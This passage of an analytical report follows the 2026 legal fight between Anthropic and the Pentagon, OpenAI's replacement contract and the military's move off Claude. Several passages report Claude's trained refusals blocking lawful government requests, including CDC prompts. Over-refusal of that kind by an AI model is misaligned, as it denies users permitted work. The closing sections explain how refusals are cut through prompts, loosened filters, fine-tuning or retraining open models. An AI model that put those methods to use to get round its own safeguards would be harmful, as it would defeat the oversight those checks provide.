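Voters elect the president who commands the military, and Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier can forbid something the law allows, it is making military policy, and its power grows as the military depends more on its product.

The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack may not have time to call, and cannot plan around the answer without knowing it in advance.

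A second worry arose after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals ruling at length, links this to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The court record does not show what the executive was worried about, or that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop anything. But a military planner could reasonably dislike being unsure whether the software would keep working.

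Claude's trained refusals were a further worry. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In a mild example from 2025, described in the California record, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency did not suspect malice, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

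In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued the Pentagon's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected to a company supplying something mission-critical while keeping control over its lawful military uses, because this leaves the military uncertain about what it can do.

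All of this gives the Pentagon good reasons to buy from another company, but much weaker reasons to stop others from buying Claude.

### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly because Claude was not good enough at it. Models like Claude can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A company that knows its missile guidance fails in heavy rain should tell the buyer, and may well decline to sell it for use in storms.

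The surveillance objection was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it was mostly about gaps in the law. The company argued that AI lets the government watch Americans in new ways, which lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the current rules. When analysts had to read people's travel records, purchases and public posts one file at a time, the cost of their labor protected most people. A model could combine the files of millions of people in an afternoon, and if an agency holds those files lawfully, every step might still be legal. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would then give little protection.

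The reliability argument weakens as models improve, and the Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons itself and should decide when they are ready. Testing wouldn't resolve the surveillance problem, which gets worse as models improve. But the surveillance argument is that the law has gaps, and filling them is normally Congress's job.

In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and said that the company had never objected to particular operations. But he thought that a seller could withhold two uses of its product and let a buyer who found that unacceptable go elsewhere. This seems right to me as a description of ordinary commerce, since sellers often restrict how customers use their products, though it does not oblige the Pentagon to remain a customer.

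### The deadline and the Defense Production Act

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them, and that no supplier would hold a veto. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

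He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency.

As an alternative, Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel the company to supply Claude without the two restrictions. Congress passed the law in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other work. Presidents Trump and Biden both used it to obtain medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

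The act probably does not reach that far. Ordering a software company to rewrite its terms of use differs from ordering a factory to make ventilators first. Dropping the contractual ban also might not have been enough, since Claude could still have refused some tasks. The government might then have had to order Anthropic to retrain the model, which would have come closer to directing a frontier lab's development work than anything in the 2025 contracts. The government never carried out the threat.

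The two threats were in tension, because one treated Anthropic as a supplier the country could not do without and the other treated it as a danger to be expelled. They were not strictly contradictory, since a military can depend on a company it distrusts. But the government seems to have chosen between them based on which would pressure Anthropic more effectively.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that it "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

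### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

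A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". As worded, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from paying for Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized this ban, but never withdrew it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same night as Hegseth's post.

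Civilian agencies quickly restricted or dropped Anthropic's products. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The dispute over autonomous weapons cannot explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to give up Claude, because a housing regulator has no part in choosing military targets.

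### The designation of 3 March

Hegseth made the designation formal on Tuesday, 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to contractors' work under defense contracts.

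Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. He argued that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions and had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He called the model a black box controlled by a hostile party that might disable it or change its behavior during a battle. He also complained that Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and had become "increasingly hostile" through the press.

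Michael warned the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he had dropped that warning and wrote only about the risks of updates. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model also does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it.

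Michael had also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, telling him, "I think we are very close here." That is hard to reconcile with his having just described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two lawsuits and a split in April

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. It needed both because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under § 4713, while an ordinary district court could hear a challenge to the two social media orders and the § 3252 designation.

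On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the government from enforcing the measures before her. The administration then removed the risk labels and took steps to let government staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post reproduced in Fox News' *US military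 confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could keep working with it.

### The California ruling

Lin made her final decision on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process, and exceeded the authority that § 3252 gives the Pentagon.

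To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. Lin relied largely on the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained in a post of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited the company's public statements in a memorandum as a reason for its growing "risk level". The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted stricter limits for two years and given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

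The two years of calm are weaker evidence than Lin suggests, because the Pentagon only began asking Anthropic to lift the limits in fall 2025. Her point about timing is stronger, and so is the government's concession in its filings that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Accepting "all lawful uses" would therefore not have removed the supposed danger.

On due process, Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before barring it from federal work. A single letter from Anthropic could then have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to deployed models.

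Lin read the statute narrowly. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin concluded that it was aimed at covert attacks and did not apply to a company that openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

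Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its argument that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no part in the penalties. The Pentagon lost the power to punish Anthropic under this particular law, but it remained free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The three appeals judges had already indicated their leanings at the oral argument in May. Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas was more concerned with the next version of Claude, saying AI would be "totally different" in three months. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic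 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Section 4713, which dates from 2018, is broader than the law Lin had considered. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use, among other things. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense because it trains the model not to do certain things. He did not doubt the company's good intentions, but wrote that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons.

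Anthropic replied that it has no back door or "kill switch" in deployed models. Katsas at most accepted this for the sake of argument, since it did not affect his reasoning. He reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, that Anthropic shapes each of them, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the government's best argument in either case, because a lab has a great deal of control over the next model it delivers even if it has none over the models it has already delivered.

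The majority also rejected the complaint that Hegseth had skipped the required advance notice. The law allows him to delay notice when national security is urgent. The judges found that any misuse of that exception was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response, and rejected it on 3 June. They also ruled that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without studying every use of Claude by every major contractor. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

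Henderson disagreed about the word "manipulate", which appears at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Based on those other terms, she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

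The majority's reading has some support in the text, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary". But nearly every software company limits what its product can do, and on that reading almost all of those limits could count as manipulation. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, though neither requirement looks hard to meet after this ruling.

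CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors unsure what now counts as a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

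### Why both results can stand

The two courts reviewed different orders under different laws:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Orders under review | The posts by Trump and Hegseth, and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 exclusion |
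| Reason found for the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Set aside | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A company can fall under one law but not the other. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott, and civilian agencies cannot enforce the president's ban.

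The courts' explanations for the penalties are harder to reconcile. Lin saw the penalties as punishment for speech, while Katsas and Rao saw them as the result of a failed negotiation, though both courts relied heavily on Michael's memorandum. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused the contract term, which supports Katsas and Rao. But the language of the posts three days later and the attempt to stop boot-makers and housing regulators from using Claude support Lin. Most likely, Anthropic's refusal triggered the penalties and its public criticism made them much harsher.

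### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's main warning, that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. Several outside groups filed briefs in support.

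By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but a divided panel and a new reading of an important statute also make rehearing more likely than usual.

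The government appealed Lin's March injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it did. No appeal of her August decision seems to be public.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract was a small loss, since the government had obligated just under $2 million at signing. It is also a little unclear whether the contract has ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice, but the government argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended.

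The danger to the rest of Anthropic's business was much greater. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried or unsure about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to drop it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that all the penalties together would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

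Anthropic forecast those billions while asking a court for help. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation rose in the months that followed. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already blocking the worst of the penalties. Both sides have a point, and nobody has measured what the February orders would have cost if they had stayed in force.

The surviving exclusion affects more than the work it legally covers. It bars Claude only from Pentagon work, so an aircraft maker can still use Claude for its civilian jets. But keeping Claude out of every military project while using it elsewhere takes effort, and a mistake could put a contract at risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Some will probably decide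 that stopping is simpler.

In February the government openly told the whole defense industry to drop Anthropic, which meets the refusal test for state direction. Since the two rulings it can do so only for military work, but that is still enough to make another lab think carefully before refusing. However, the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to loosen limits on how its models are used. It did not ask Anthropic to train a stronger model or to train one sooner.

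### The agencies that wanted Mythos

Anthropic announced a powerful new model called Mythos on 7 April, while the courts were considering whether the company endangered national security. It offered Mythos first for defensive cybersecurity, through a program called Project Glasswing, and briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April, Amodei held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about working together on the model.

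Press reports in the court record from around the same time described the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA as starting to use Mythos. The White House budget office was setting up procedures so that other agencies could use it too. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose exclusion of Anthropic was in force at the time.

Lin thought no government would seek such help from a company it really suspected of sabotage. That argument is persuasive, but it leaves out a possible defense. An agency can use a model to look for security flaws, have its own experts check the results, and still not want to rely on the same supplier in combat. This defense cannot explain the president's February order that every agency immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Lin's injunction had blocked that order by the time agencies took up Mythos, so they were allowed but not required to use the model.

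Mythos probably made refusal less damaging for Anthropic, since officials had a strong reason to keep talking to a company whose model they wanted. If other labs draw the same lesson, the dispute could intensify the race in a way nobody in the government intended, because they would also want the best model as protection against the state. That protection has limits, since in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

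## The companies that replaced Anthropic on classified networks

When Hegseth cut Anthropic off on 27 February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model the Pentagon relied on for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake with or without a dispute. By May the Pentagon had arranged for eight companies to supply or host replacements. OpenAI was the first, and its contract is the best available evidence of how much control a lab could keep after the government had made an example of Anthropic.

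### OpenAI's deal on the night of the ban

Sam Altman announced late that Friday that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement reflected OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

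OpenAI had stayed out of classified work until then because, it said, its safeguards were not ready. It was also under the same pressure as Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that the Pentagon wanted all four labs to allow "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. By that Friday evening OpenAI knew what could happen to a lab that refused. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

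In its statement on the deal, OpenAI listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The Pentagon accepted these within hours of expelling Anthropic for insisting on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which seems largely because of how OpenAI's limits were worded. OpenAI's contract starts by allowing "all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow mostly restate existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses.

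| | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI's contract says |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added on 2 March) |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, plus filters and cleared staff, by OpenAI's account |

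The weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires a human to control a particular weapon, the clause does not stop the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's model direct it. The contract also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive on testing AI in autonomous weapons, which suggests that the Pentagon has not ruled out such weapons.

OpenAI also relies on a technical limit. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio. It is much less convincing for the kind of autonomous warfare the D.C. Circuit described, because a model in a data center could choose a target and launch the strike over a working connection.

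OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, even if a later government loosens them. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the testing directive, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy in general, which a government lawyer could take to mean whatever is in force at the time.

### The surveillance amendment

The version announced in February banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied the ban to existing surveillance laws. Fortune (2026) reported that legal and policy experts saw a potential gap, because the law on large-scale analysis of Americans' data is unclear. The Pentagon can already collect material from social media posts to concealed carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). As Anthropic had complained, a promise to obey the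 law would leave most of that material available.

OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement on 2 March, after a backlash from the public and inside the company. The agreement now bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Scientific American described the additions as the surveillance guardrails that Anthropic had advocated.

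This closes much of the gap. On paper it goes beyond what Anthropic wanted, since it protects a single American as well as millions. But it covers only deliberate surveillance. If analysts tracing a foreign spy network had the model search phone records that include thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could say it never meant to monitor them. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it forbids nothing the law permits.

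The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Altman as saying that such use would take "a follow-on modification", so the two sides could lift the limit whenever they both agreed to.

OpenAI won these changes within three days of Anthropic's expulsion. It had some bargaining power, since the Pentagon was replacing its only classified frontier model and would have struggled if it lost a second supplier. OpenAI also asked politely and had already conceded the principle of lawful use, which Hegseth seems to have cared about most.

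### What OpenAI can see and stop

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks, and its monitor there could not block anything. OpenAI says it has kept "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around a model. It can run and update classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. Safety researchers with security clearances will be involved, along with the engineers it places with the military. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

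If this account is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more practical power to interrupt military work than Anthropic ever had. Michael had justified excluding Anthropic partly by warning that a supplier might change its model's behavior during a battle, and a lab that can update the filters could cause a similar disruption. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, or OpenAI's rights may be narrower than its statement implies, and the Pentagon must approve each change to the filters. The contract's blacked-out section on oversight might show which explanation is right.

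OpenAI would have trouble enforcing some of these limits even with a filter it fully controls. A request to rank ten buildings by military value looks the same whether a human planner will study the answer or a program will pass it straight to a drone. To catch the second case, which is forbidden, OpenAI would have to know what happens after the model replies. *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) also reports doubts about whether the promised limits hold up under existing laws and policies.

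### The dispute over contract version P00003

In September 2026 The Intercept published part of another version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. OpenAI's tasks in that version included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February.

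OpenAI denies accepting the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the released text was an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon removed it before signing.

The Intercept had asked the government for final, signed contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version with the disputed phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, then suggested that the document might be a draft. He promised to explain how the Pentagon came to release it, but stopped replying. Some days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date.

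The question appears to be open, because neither side seems to have published the signed version. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if OpenAI had signed a contract containing it on 6 February and the classified agreement had replaced that contract three weeks later. Evans made a broader denial, saying OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language.

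OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Companies and agencies exchange many drafts, so an official could have released the wrong file and misled the government's lawyer. But either side could settle the dispute by publishing the relevant page, which by OpenAI's account contains nothing embarrassing.

Both sides' accounts imply that the Pentagon asked for the wording. The Pentagon was then pressing Anthropic to drop its contractual limits, so officials wanted fewer restrictions in the contracts and fewer refusals from the models. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who had criticized the 2025 awards, said the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". But the request could have had a milder purpose, since Anthropic had already made Claude Gov refuse less often so that it could handle classified documents.

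### The agreements of 1 May

On the morning of 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named seven companies that had agreed to deploy their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, so early reports list seven companies and later ones list eight. SpaceX was on the list as the owner of xAI.

Michael described three kinds of supplier in a CNBC interview that day. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Google, sell proprietary models, while Microsoft and Amazon provide infrastructure. Others offer what he called "open source" models, which were a new effort for the department. NVIDIA, best known for its chips, publishes the Nemotron family of open models and backs the start-up Reflection.

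The Pentagon said it would use the companies' technology for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the wording was a smart response to public anxiety about military AI. The phrase commits the military to obeying the law, but it also resembles the demand that Anthropic rejected, because it doesn't let a company forbid lawful uses.

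Little else about the terms is public. The Pentagon gave no prices and no date for when the models would be available, and Breaking Defense could not establish whether the Pentagon was paying the companies anything. A spokesperson said that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the agreements covered, and DefenseScoop could not find out whether all eight companies had permission to operate on the networks. The announcement was therefore partly a statement of intent. With it, the Pentagon also showed Anthropic, whose lawsuits were still under way, that it could turn to other suppliers.

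Kahn called the expansion "long overdue". She pointed out that much of the Pentagon's classified work is paperwork, such as filling in rigid forms and preparing reading for meetings. Staff with several models could compare the models' answers and learn that each makes different mistakes. She also wanted the Pentagon to train users against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

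The open models could weaken the labs' bargaining position more than any contract clause could. As with Llama, the Pentagon can retrain an open model to remove its refusals without the developer's permission. An official who thinks ChatGPT refuses too many requests could tell OpenAI that the department will adapt Nemotron instead. How seriously OpenAI takes that threat depends on how good the open model is, because switching to a much weaker one would give the Pentagon worse intelligence analysis.

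### Moving the work off Claude

Hegseth's post of 27 February gave Anthropic six months, until late August, to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 17 March Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said the Pentagon would need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). The military had just called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, but it was still relying on the company's products in combat. The Wall Street Journal had reported that month, according to The Intercept, that US Central Command was using Claude for tasks including "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

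Replacing Claude with another model on a classified network requires new security approvals and a connection to the software that staff already use. Instructions written for Claude may produce worse answers from Grok, so people have to rewrite them and check the results again. Palantir's software made some of this work easier because it can work with several models.

The Pentagon missed Hegseth's first deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's systems, including Maven, had moved "months ago". The Pentagon was therefore close to finishing when the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September, and a win for Anthropic that day would not have put Claude back into the systems it had lost.

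The Pentagon probably met the new target or narrowly missed it, but no official seems to have confirmed that the last tenth has moved. The best evidence is a television interview on 11 October with Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief. Asked about Anthropic's models at the Pentagon, he said, "It's already been replaced", and added that the change had not affected operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named xAI, OpenAI and Google as suppliers, along with open models such as Nemotron. Sankar would know about the replacement in Maven, but that was already done in September. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since he said the main attraction of the software he sells is that customers can switch models.

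The Pentagon does not appear to have published what the move cost. The cost would include new security approvals, staff time and payments to contractors for rebuilding and testing their tools. Much of that work would have been necessary anyway if the Pentagon wanted several suppliers, so it is hard to say how much of the expense came from the dispute.

It is also unclear whether users ended up with better tools. Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He had led the case against Anthropic, and he did not say which version of Claude the users were comparing. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But that official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, which could not read the office inbox or connect to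 other software, so Claude would probably have been slow there too.

Some smaller companies gained from the dispute. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that defense AI start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors. The dispute offers mixed evidence about the frontier labs' bargaining power. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace a single supplier, and used its products in a war in the meantime. But it now has several suppliers, so the next lab to refuse a demand would probably be easier to replace.

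### What "military-tuned" could mean

DefenseScoop described the replacement models as "military-tuned" and "government-tuned" without explaining either term. Nobody has published a technical account of the models. A lab could adapt a model for the military in at least three ways, and each would affect refusals differently.

The simplest way to get a model to answer military requests it would otherwise refuse is to change the standing instructions it receives with every request. The lab might tell it that the user is a military planner and that questions about weapons are normal. Engineers can reverse this in minutes. They can also loosen the filters around the model, which Google has reportedly agreed to do at the government's request. The most thorough method is fine-tuning, in which engineers train a copy of the model on requests it used to refuse, paired with the answers the military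 wants. The copy then behaves differently even without special instructions.

OpenAI's "Mission Models" sound like fine-tuned models. The classified agreement carried that heading over from P00003. In its February statement, OpenAI said it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That does not rule out a separate model that has had safety training but refuses much less than the public one.

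The military has a practical reason to want this. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. That planner would quickly fall behind if the software refused every twentieth request. The pace is also a reason for caution, because it leaves the planner about 14 seconds to consider each strike. Sankar insists that AI does not pick the targets, but a person working that fast could not check much of what it had prepared.

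Two models with similarly low refusal rates can differ in which requests they refuse. Suppose military staff send an ordinary model 1,000 requests and it refuses 100. Ninety of those are for lawful tasks, such as estimating the damage from a bomb. The other ten are for tracking American protesters with purchased phone data, which OpenAI's contract forbids. Engineers could tune the model until it refused only those ten, or until it refused nothing. The Pentagon could reasonably call either result "minimal", but only the first model would still refuse the surveillance that the contract forbids.

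This is the clearest sign so far that the state is shaping how a frontier model behaves. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would refuse requests less often, and OpenAI has a contract to work on some kind of special models. The existing model could probably already do what the Pentagon wanted, so OpenAI could meet the request with a fine-tuned copy, without training a stronger model.

Khlaaf objects to weak safeguards, but she also told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to decide how far to constrain a state's use of AI in war, where states have obligations. Both concerns are hard to satisfy together, because an elected government making these decisions will sometimes want fewer refusals than a company would choose. The stronger complaint is about secrecy. The text on Mission Models is blacked out, so the public cannot tell what the military's version of ChatGPT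 would still refuse to do.

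## The directives and export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration toughened its rules for buying AI. A lab that dislikes the Pentagon's contract terms can turn down the contract, but the administration also used powers that apply to labs whether or not they sell to the military. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. On 5 June he signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. A week later the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company withdrew them for all users.

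The legal force of these measures differs a good deal:

| | Whom it binds | Legal basis | What a lab risks by not cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Pentagon contract | The Pentagon and the company | Purchasing law | The sale |
| Order of 2 June | Federal agencies | The president's general authority | Nothing, under the order itself |
| Memorandum of 5 June | National security agencies | The president's general authority | Contracts and subcontracts |
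| Letter of 12 June | Anthropic | Export control regulations | Civil and criminal penalties |

### Review before release

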